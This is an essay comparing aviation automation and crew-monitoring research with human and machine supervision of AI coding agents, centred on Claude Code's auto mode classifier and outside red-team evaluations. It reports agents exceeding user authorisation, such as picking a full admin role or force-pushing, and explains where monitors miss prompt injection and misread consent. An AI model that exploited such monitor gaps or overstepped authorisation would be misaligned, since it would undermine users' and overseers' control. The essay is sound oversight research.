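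Pilots also lose the habit of checking because the items they skip are nearly always correct, so the flight continues normally and they have no reason to change. Reading a familiar list item by item feels slow, and airlines may encourage the shortcut by asking crews to be deliberate while also pressing them to leave on time.

The callout crews missed most often was "1,000 feet to go", which a pilot makes as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed it about a third of the time, often because they waited for an automatic chime. The chime is very reliable, but if the crew has set the automation incorrectly, the aircraft may not level off and the chime may not sound. A pilot who relies on the chime would then have no warning just when the callout is most useful.

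Pilots also didn't always speak up about errors. When captains were monitoring, they corrected 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, but first officers corrected only 12.1% of the captain's. The observations can't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about more of them. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots most often said they hadn't challenged an error because they thought it too minor to mention. First officers also tended to hint, while captains gave commands.

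An agent has no rank, but a senior colleague may have approved its work. A junior programmer who rejects an agent's code may also be telling that colleague that the feature isn't ready. Crew training tries to make it easier to challenge senior colleagues by teaching pilots to expect errors from everyone, so that pointing one out carries less stigma.

Some pilots had found ways to make sure that someone actually looked during a check. One first officer pointed at each switch as he called it out. Another set up a change in the flight management system and waited for the captain to look before activating it. The FAA's 2017 circular similarly recommends that pilots answer checklist items with the actual setting, because "set" or "checked" gives little information. A supervisor who has tested a refund could likewise record the amount the program returned, such as "$0", instead of writing "tested",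 because recording the amount requires looking at the result.

### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested more directly whether a second person protects against automation bias. They compared students working in pairs with students working alone in a flight simulation, and measured two kinds of mistake. An omission error means missing a problem because the automation didn't report it, and a commission error means following an automated instruction that other information contradicts.

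Pairs were as likely as individuals to make both omission and commission errors. Participants trained about automation bias made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train people to notice silent failures, since missing one is an omission error.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the work with professional crews and found that the bias persisted. Neither training nor display prompts to verify automated information had a detectable effect. Some pilots who responded to a false engine fire warning later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared on their displays. Supervisors' own accounts of what they checked may be similarly unreliable.

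A second person may still help despite these results, since small studies can miss a moderate benefit. Crew members also divide up the work, talk to each other and look at the same displays, so two reviewers who each examine an agent's work separately might do better.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose that one checker catches 40% of faults, close to the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. A second checker with the same detection rate looks at everything too. If the first catches a share p of all faults, and the second catches a share q of the faults the first one missed, then together they catch:

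p + (1 − p) × q

| Situation | p | q | Caught together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches 40%, independently | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Each relaxes to 25% because the other is there | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| Each catches 40%, but they miss the same faults | 40% | 0% | 40% |

In the second row, the employer pays for two people but gets only slightly better monitoring than one careful person would provide. If each relaxes enough that their detection rate falls below about 22.5%, the pair does worse than that one person.

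Checkers can also miss the same faults without influencing each other, because some faults are hard. Nine of 12 people in the programming study fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed the defect in merging classes. If those results were each person's chance of success and the two defects were equally common, two people working separately would catch about 94% of the refund defects and 16% of the class defects, or 55% overall. Someone who knew only the average success rate of 42% and assumed independence would expect 66%.

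A second checker is most useful when they look for different things than the first. One reviewer could read the code while the other writes tests from the customer's requirements without seeing the code. The second reviewer might then try a class that ends at ten followed by one that starts at ten. Two people who read the agent's summary are more likely to miss the same defect.

An employer can estimate q by planting faults, recording which ones the first reviewer misses, and seeing how many of those the second reviewer finds. The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided. To see whether reviewers relax, the employer could tell some that a colleague will also check the work and others that nobody else will, then compare the results.

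Each added reviewer catches fewer new faults than the last, even when the reviewers are independent. If each catches 40% of faults, the first finds 40 in every 100, the second finds another 24 and the third about 14 more. Another reviewer may be worth paying for when the agent is changing a hospital's drug records, but probably not when it is building a demonstration that nobody will use again.

### A second AI reviewer

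A second AI model is a much cheaper reviewer than a person, and it doesn't tire. But it may make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if both are the same model. If an agent misreads "merge overlapping classes", a reviewer that misreads it the same way will approve the wrong program, for reasons that make sense under that reading.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models are. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies, so using a reviewer model from a different company may help less than hoped.

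These results measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, so they don't give a value for q. An employer needs to know how often the second model catches the first one's mistakes. Reviewing code also differs from answering test questions because the reviewer can run the program. A model that would make the same mistake when writing the code might still notice it when a test fails.

A person who checks commands after a machine can have this problem too. In Anthropic's test, the paid testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the company's software let through (about 5%), well below their overall rate.

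### Making people reason before they approve

A developer can try to make the existing reviewer think more carefully instead of adding another. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to include "strategic points of friction", moments where the software slows the person down. They base this on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, habitual judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. People who have settled into quick approvals don't easily switch to deliberate reasoning mid-task, so the software has to prompt them.

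The best evidence for this comes from outside agent supervision. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people made decisions about food with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some saw the advice only if they asked for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

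The people in that experiment made short, separate decisions. A programmer might answer a hundred prompts in a day, and would probably come to answer any fixed question as automatically as a pilot answers a checklist. The extra step would make more sense if it were used only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

The content of the prompt probably matters too. "Please verify this output" doesn't help someone decide what to test, which was the main difficulty in the programming study. A better prompt might ask the supervisor to name one requirement the code could have broken and test it before seeing the agent's summary. For the gym program, someone who wrote "refunds" would be much closer to finding the defect. This proposal still needs a trial that compares it with an ordinary approval button, measuring how many planted defects people catch and how much time each method takes.

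Feedback looks promising too, because programmers in that study fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out. Feedback would also fill the gap that the Flight Safety Foundation identified for pilots.

The evidence for the various proposals is uneven:

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| New title and written duties | In use at airlines; the FAA's circulars give no comparison of detection rates |
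| Training about automation bias | Fewer commission errors among students; no detectable effect on professional crews |
| Prompts to verify automated information | No detectable effect on professional crews |
| Feedback on missed faults | Higher detection with a coding agent, but no comparison group |
| Second person | No detectable benefit in simulated flight |
| Second AI reviewer | Evidence of shared mistakes on test questions, which doesn't measure review of agents' work |
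| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Less overreliance in decisions about food |
| Rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, who report no trial with agents |

Of these, feedback seems the best to try first. At least some of the evidence for it comes from people working with a coding agent, and an employer who plants defects in order to give feedback also learns what share of them people catch.

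### Writing down the supervisor's job

Before supervisors can be trained or given feedback, someone has to decide what they are supposed to catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for specifying this, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Oversight includes both monitoring and intervening, and is judged by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

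The framework separates the task from the oversight of the task, and describes the people, technology and organisation involved in each. Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The same headings work for an invented team whose coding agent maintains the gym's billing program:

| Part of the job | Brain scans | Gym billing |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Detect acute bleeding and give a diagnosis | Change the billing code without charging anyone wrongly |
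| What oversight should prevent | Diagnostic errors and problems in the workflow | Wrong totals, lost payment records, changes outside the billing folder |
| Who oversees | A senior radiologist and clinical safety officers | A programmer who knows the billing rules and didn't request the change |
| Tools | Software that records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes | A separate copy of the program with sample payments, refunds and cancellations |
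| Organisation | Time for review, clear responsibilities, contact between junior and senior staff | Review time set aside each day, and authority to delay a release |

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by how quickly it acts. In real time, the programmer stops a faulty change before customers see it. At what they call the systemic level, someone reviews a month of faults, notices, for instance, that the agent often mishandles refunds, and changes its instructions or adds a test. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Airline pilots depend on a similar division when they report a confusing automation mode, because they can correct one flight but can't redesign the autopilot.

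Gaube and colleagues say human oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the one before. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it well enough that the two do better together than either does alone. The third requires the person to leave good work alone as well as correct bad work. An employer should decide which of these it expects, because a programmer who can take over from a crashed agent may still be unable to spot a wrong total.

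The framework describes oversight, so a completed table can reveal that the supervisor's job is impossible, but it doesn't show that the supervisor will catch anything. In the programming study, people who fixed a silent defect took an average of 10.8 minutes on a single function. If the billing agent writes 30 functions of that size a day, reviewing them that carefully would take 5.4 hours. A team that has set aside one hour needs to give the agent less work, find more reviewers or decide which functions will go unchecked.

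## Whether machines should do the watching

A team that has one hour to do 5.4 hours of review could give some of the checking to software. Airlines made a similar choice in the 1970s, when they installed an alarm to warn crews who were about to fly into the ground. Far fewer crews flew into the ground afterwards, but pilots also learned to doubt the alarm.

### The ground proximity warning system

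In the early 1970s several crews flew working aircraft into mountains or water without realising it. After one of these accidents, the crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington in December 1974, the FAA required ground proximity warning systems on large turbine-powered airliners.

The basic system measures the aircraft's height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* lists five conditions that trigger a warning: the aircraft is descending too fast, the ground is getting closer too fast, the aircraft is losing height after takeoff, it is near the ground but not set up to land, or it has dropped below the radio beam that leads down to the runway. A light comes on and a recording plays "whoop whoop, pull up".

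Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, counted 17 accidents of this kind among US airliners from 1971 to 1975 and two from 1976 to 1980. In one of those two, the alarm sounded and the crew ignored it. Porter and Loomis put the probability that chance alone would produce such a drop at less than seven in a million. That figure is probably too low, because it matches a calculation that treats 17 as the normal number for five years, when regulators had acted after an unusually bad run. If 19 accidents had fallen at random across two equal periods, the chance of two or fewer in the second would be about one in 2,700, so luck is still a poor explanation.

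The alarm's share of the credit is less clear, because air traffic controllers' radar gained its own low-altitude warning in the same period. In 18 of the incident reports that Porter and Loomis read, the first warning came from either the alarm or the radar. They judged that six of these incidents would otherwise have ended in disaster, and credited each system with preventing three.

The alarm also had gaps. Because it measured only the ground directly below, it gave 10 to 15 seconds' warning or less in steep terrain, according to Smithsonian magazine. In 1989 a Boeing 707 hit a ridge in the Azores six and a half seconds after its warning began, killing all 144 people on board. The plane would have cleared the ridge if it had been only about 100 feet higher. The next year a Boeing 737 crashed in Alaska with no warning, because early models stopped giving warnings once an aircraft was set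 up to land on an approach without a guiding beam. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-92-39 through -44* (1992) cited both crashes in arguing for better equipment.

An enhanced system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and looks ahead along its path, giving the crew 30 to 120 seconds of warning. It also keeps working when the aircraft is set up to land. The FAA (2000) made it compulsory, and Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reported that no US-registered aeroplane fitted with it had yet had a flight-into-terrain accident. Airbus, in *Accident Rates*, reports that the fatal accident rate for flight into terrain is 87% lower for the generation of jets that introduced these systems than for the generation before. Airbus also credits better navigation displays and flight management computers, which help pilots see where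 they are before any alarm is needed.

### What false alarms did to pilots

The early system gave unwanted warnings on as many as one approach in ten. Pilots began to check their instruments before they reacted. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* cites a Boeing paper on this "delayed response syndrome". Pilots normally respond to a critical warning in one to four seconds, but flight recorders showed them taking five to 15 seconds or more to respond to this one.

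One of the NTSB's examples is a Boeing 727 that came down in the water near Pensacola, Florida, in 1978. The alarm sounded for nine seconds before the flight engineer switched it off, mistakenly believing he had been told to. Three passengers drowned. Distrust of the alarm may not fully explain what happened, though. According to a later NTSB letter, both pilots thought the alarm meant they were descending too fast, and the captain did slow the descent. They took some notice of the warning, but they couldn't tell from "pull up" which condition had set it off.

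The NTSB wanted pilots who got a warning when they couldn't see the ground to climb immediately, without analysing whether the warning was real. It generally disliked conditioned responses in the cockpit, but thought an imminent crash left no time for anything else. Under this rule, the warning system determines what the pilot does, and the pilot carries it out without exercising judgement.

Pilots now seem to react faster. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they most often respond to the enhanced system in two seconds. That figure comes from Honeywell, which makes the equipment, and according to IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), it covers only alerts to which pilots responded. NBAA's working group on these accidents calls response rates "generally quite poor". Both can be true if pilots who respond do so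 quickly and many others don't respond.

Pilots still have reasons to doubt automated warnings. A British study described in FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* found seven times as many false and nuisance warnings as genuine ones. In Honeywell's data, only about 2% of look-ahead terrain alerts came from aircraft that were descending too early or actually flying towards terrain. In 44% of the alerts, the destination runway was missing from the system's database, often because the operator hadn't installed the latest version.

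The enhanced system also depends on satellite navigation, as does much of the crew's own navigation. The basic system detected terrain less far ahead, but it measured height above the ground itself. When someone transmits false satellite signals, the crew's displays and the enhanced system's alarm can both be wrong at the same time. IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, warns of both false alerts and missing ones. A working group whose findings were circulated by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, called the number of false alerts "astounding". One pilot told KEYT, a Californian news station, that crews sometimes have to use a switch that silences the terrain alarms.

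### How auto mode checks an agent

The software that now replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes how it works:

1. When the agent reads a file, a web page or a program's output, separate software scans the text for prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker has planted there. If it finds any, it adds a warning for the agent.
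2. The agent proposes an action. Reading and searching files needs no further check, and neither does anything covered by a narrow rule that the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the project's version history lets the user review them later.
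4. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands.
5. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step. It applies more than twenty rules on what to block, a few exceptions, and what the user asked for.
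6. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If it is running with nobody to ask, it stops.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved, for example by claiming that the user implicitly agreed to it. The classifier can often judge an action without them. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch, which is visible from the request and the command alone.

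A cockpit alarm works only if the pilot believes it, so every false warning makes the next real one less useful. Auto mode blocks the action itself, and after a false block the agent usually needs only one more attempt, so auto mode can still work well with many false blocks. Suppose 10 of an agent's 6,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic published in March, auto mode would block about eight of them and about 24 safe actions. Three-quarters of the blocks would be false. That ratio might well ruin a cockpit alarm, but auto mode's user would hardly notice the false blocks.

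### How often auto mode is wrong

Those error rates come from three tests that Anthropic ran itself. One used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. Another used 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The last used 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
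|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false blocks, but it lets through more than twice as many unauthorised actions. A hospital or a bank might prefer the quick check alone and accept the interruptions.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases. About nine of those were misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes unauthorised actions that nobody noticed, and auto mode may do better or worse on those.

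The company's other evidence, from August, comes from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and a model then graded for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode was still optional, so the users who chose it may have been doing different work from those who didn't. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged.

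Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks Apollo had shared, then Apollo retested it on a set Anthropic hadn't seen. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

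### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare how Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex handle prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led the agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode.

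With permission checks bypassed and no monitor in place, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If three models each faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. This is a good result for the models, but it shows very little about the monitor because auto mode could hardly improve on it.

The same evaluation contains better evidence for machine monitors, from tests of a competitor's model. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automatic reviewer, so the reviewer prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have worked.

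Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. It also used its own browser connection, so the test left out protections that the two companies build into theirs. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. Ten runs of one scenario also provide less information than ten different scenarios would. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of other scenarios succeeding.

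The software developer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after Anthropic published these results. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with paid testers. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidents, and wanted more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions make the agent download a second, malicious package.

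Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This restriction doesn't depend on a human or machine recognising a bad command. It also makes an agent less useful, and Anthropic objects that isolating an agent takes a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability. Restricting access can be combined with monitoring. An agent that has no password for the customer database can't delete it, and a monitor can check what the agent does with the access it still has.

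### When the monitor and the agent make the same mistake

When auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent could also run on Sonnet 4.6, so the same model could both choose an action and judge it. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model is less useful as a check than its own detection rate suggests.

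Anthropic addresses this by giving the classifier different information. In the company's tests, the classifier did worse on unauthorised actions when it was shown the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. It missed the fewest unauthorised actions when shown only the commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the version in use, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it.

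Different information doesn't help when both models misinterpret the same sentence. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user's request as consent. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then does a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of those changes. The user never mentioned a force-push, but the classifier treats the request as permission for one, much as the agent presumably did. Anthropic has tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix so far has done more harm than good.

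The user has the advantage here, because only the user knows what "clean up" was supposed to cover. But a user in auto mode isn't asked, and finds out only by noticing that the history is gone.

### Rare escalations

Bainbridge's objection to automatic alarms also applies to auto mode. The system now prompts the user very rarely, yet the user is expected to deal with the cases it couldn't handle. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include any blocks, and auto mode returns to manual approval only after at least three. At a false block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions, so a user could easily go weeks without being asked anything.

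This task is partly easier than the pilot's, because the agent stops and waits when Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user doesn't have to spot a changed mode on a display or react within five seconds, but does have to work out what the agent has been doing, perhaps for hours, and why the classifier objected. A bare command with an approval button would be a poor starting point, as the "pull up" warning was at Pensacola. It would help if the prompt also showed the user's original request, the blocked actions and the reason for each block.

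The actions that auto mode wrongly allows are harder to watch for, because nothing calls the user's attention to them. A user who reads every command carefully would be worse off switching to auto mode, and Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for such a person. The paid testers' results suggest that few people read that carefully, so for most users auto mode probably removes a safeguard that was hardly working.

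Auto mode's classifier doesn't replace the review of finished work, however. It looks for dangerous actions, and writing a program that ignores refunds isn't one. The agent would also write that program inside the project folder, where edits bypass the classifier. Every silent defect in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues could pass through auto mode the same way.

### Plans and permission prompts

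If machines check individual actions, people can turn their attention elsewhere. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which hints that people should focus on reviewing plans. Anthropic's August announcement omits the number of cases and what happened after a rejection. In March the company had reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, which implies a 7% rejection rate. Either that rate fell by more than half in five months, or the two posts counted different users or prompts.

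Users may reject plans more often than commands only because plans differ more often from what they want. But the 39% rejection rate for plans rules out the possibility that users approve most plans reflexively, while the 3% rate for commands is consistent with reflexive approval.

Users might give plans more thought than permission prompts because a plan describes the work in terms of their goal and usually arrives before the agent has done anything, when changing direction is easy. A permission prompt shows one command from the middle of a job, and a long session has far more prompts than plans.

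To separate these explanations from a simple difference in quality, researchers could show the same dangerous step, such as deleting old payment records, to half the testers as a line in a plan and to the other half as a permission prompt. If many more people objected to it in the plan, employers would have a reason to move human approval to the plan. Even then, approving plans wouldn't catch faults that arise only in the code.

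The NTSB's advice on the cockpit alarm suggests a way to divide decisions between people and machines. The agency told pilots to obey the alarm at once when they couldn't see the ground, but let them use their judgement when they could, because a clear view is better evidence than the alarm. Users of agents have better evidence than a machine about what they meant, what their customers need and how much damage they could tolerate, but they have no such advantage when they review dozens of shell commands in an afternoon.

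So the user should decide what the agent is for, which systems it can reach and which irreversible steps it may take. Auto mode's settings cover part of this. By default it trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, but users can add other trusted systems or write rules that block an action even when someone asks for it. It is best for users to name the irreversible steps they authorise. The classifier reads the user's messages but not the agent's, so users should say in their own messages whether the agent may, for example, overwrite the shared history.

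## Where the comparison between aircraft and agents breaks down

The differences between flying an aircraft and running an agent are the main argument against using cockpit research to design supervision for agents. A difference matters here only if it changes what a supervisor can notice or stop, and a few of them help the supervisor. For example, a crew descending towards a ridge has seconds to act, while a user can take all afternoon to decide whether an agent may overwrite a shared history.

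### Time to think and the chance to undo

A crew can circle while they work on a puzzling fault, but someone still has to fly the aircraft, and it is burning fuel. An agent stopped at a permission prompt can stay there all weekend, usually with no harm except the delay.

Supervisors can often undo an agent's work, too. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is the best evidence that supervisors have time to correct mistakes, but a small share of actions can still affect a large share of jobs. If the rate were the same for all kinds of work, a job of 125 actions would include one irreversible action on average. The rate surely varies, though. Software engineering made up almost half the sample, and an agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible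 every few minutes. Claude also judged each action without seeing the rest of the job.

Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it soon enough. Suppose the gym's billing agent changes how the program stores refunds. If a programmer notices the same day, they can restore the old version in minutes. After a month, the old version may not be able to read the payments recorded since the change. Passi and Singh make the same point about single runs, where a small early mistake can compound into an expensive or irreversible one.

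The supervisor of a running agent may have less time than a pilot does. In early 2026, half of Claude Code's turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, so a user who looks away to answer a message may find the work already done. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Classic vigilance experiments, in which people watch one display for half an hour or more, therefore resemble only a small minority of turns. Their findings may still apply to someone who watches hundreds of short turns a day, but nobody seems to have tested that.

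### What counts as a deviation

A pilot monitoring usually knows what the aircraft should be doing. In the simulator study *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) counted a deviation whenever a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude or more than ten knots from the assigned speed. Two observers with the same data would get the same count, but they might well disagree about whether an agent told to "clean up the PR" had gone too far.

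Passi and Singh describe this as the difference between delegating an action and delegating discretion. An autopilot flies to the altitude it is given, but an agent must also decide what its goal means and how to reach it. Anthropic's records give a rough idea of how often the goal leaves these questions open. When Claude Code stopped work on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users also change their minds, which was the reason for 5% of their interruptions.

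A vague goal makes faults harder to catch, however closely the supervisor watches. In signal detection theory terms, acceptable and unacceptable actions look more alike when the supervisor hasn't decided what counts as acceptable. The supervisor can fix this by making the request more specific, but not by resting or removing distractions.

Agents have one advantage over autopilots here, because they can ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not ask at the right moments. It also can only ask about ambiguity it has detected, and in the force-push case the model apparently missed the ambiguity.

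Crews also face open-ended decisions, such as where to land when weather closes an airport. But monitoring experiments nearly always use planted faults that have a right answer, because researchers couldn't score the results otherwise. The findings therefore apply best to agents' work with a definite standard, such as a refund that should bring a total to zero. There are few measurements from cockpit research for work without such a standard.

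### How many agents one person can supervise

An airline crew has two people watching one aircraft, whereas one person often supervises several agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight typically ran three agents, and one had spread small, separate tasks across 20.

Research on robots and drones is a closer match than research on airliners, because it asks how many machines one operator can handle. The usual estimate is called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). Applied to agents, it is:

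agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back up. If those are ten minutes and two minutes, one person can supervise an estimated 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents. Each agent takes two minutes of the supervisor's time in every 12-minute cycle, so six agents fill that time exactly.

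This is an upper limit for an ideal case. It assumes that:

- the agents are alike and work independently of one another;
- no two of them need attention at once;
- the supervisor notices immediately when one needs attention;
- the supervisor loses no time remembering what that agent was doing.

It also leaves no slack. Studies of operators have found that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example should take on four agents, which would keep them busy for eight of every 12 minutes.

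Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured what happens when the assumptions fail. Twelve people, most of them with flying or military experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Cummings and Mitchell recorded how long drones waited for attention and added that time to the interaction time in the formula:

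agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Three minutes of waiting lowers the estimate from six agents to 10/5 + 1 = 3. In the experiment, including waits cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Cuts of that size would reduce six agents to between about two and four.

Drones sometimes queued while the operator dealt with another one. But most of the waiting (63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one) happened because an operator who was otherwise free hadn't realised that a drone needed attention. Even the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, produced the 36% cut. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of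 the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak.

Other estimates for robots are higher. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites an early study in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though the study's investigators expected the number to depend heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose fleets of five, ten and 15 drones for an experiment. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could handle about seven drones.

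None of these numbers applies directly to coding agents, because the assumptions behind them don't hold there. For example, two agents that edit the same file are not independent. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Developers also missed questions from agents and later found the agents stuck, and one developer couldn't remember what they had asked an agent to do.

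Neglect time is also hard to measure, because an agent's performance can fall below the acceptable level long before its next request to the developer. This happens, for example, if the agent misreads the goal in its second minute and carries on without an error message. A developer who takes neglect time to be the time until that request will overestimate how many agents they can supervise.

The formula gives a very small fan-out for someone who reads all the code. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. If a minute of the agent's writing takes five minutes to read, fan-out is 1/5 + 1 = 1.2 agents. A person who runs three such agents continuously has 20 seconds to read each minute of an agent's output, enough for a fifteenth of it.

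Better displays help with part of the problem. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log for each agent and shows which agents are waiting. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets 63% faster and supervised one more agent at the busiest moment. They did not report significantly more control over the agents or success in redirecting them. The published results cover work completed and how people felt about it, so they don't show whether people caught more faults.

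Supervising several agents is therefore harder than monitoring one aircraft. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that oversight gets worse when one person watches several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. However, a coding agent left waiting usually wastes only time, whereas some of the neglected drones flew into areas of enemy fire. A machine monitor can reduce the number of interruptions, but the drone operators lost track even when software did most of the work.

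### What taking over requires

Pilots who disconnect the autopilot have to control the aircraft by hand and know where it is, what comes next and which instruments to trust. Casner and colleagues tested these two kinds of skill separately.

They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator, each with a copilot who carried out routine tasks but gave no advice. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off. (The flight director shows a pilot which way to steer.)

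The pilots' manual skills were rusty in places but mostly intact, and they made few serious errors. Flying the arrival from the basic instruments alone, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and from the assigned altitude on five. Casner and colleagues found no significant difference from the pilots' results on autopilot.

Their thinking skills had held up much less well. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, 15 of 16 could tune the radio equipment and 15 could fly to the beacon, so they still knew the procedures. But seven misjudged by several miles where to abandon the landing or flew wide of that point, six then turned to the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind. Most of the serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what came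 next.

The researchers also planted faulty instruments and secretly turned off the system that would have warned about them. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 were seen checking it against another, and 12 followed the faulty reading more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), Casner said that pilots were good at noticing problems but that their "process was not so good".

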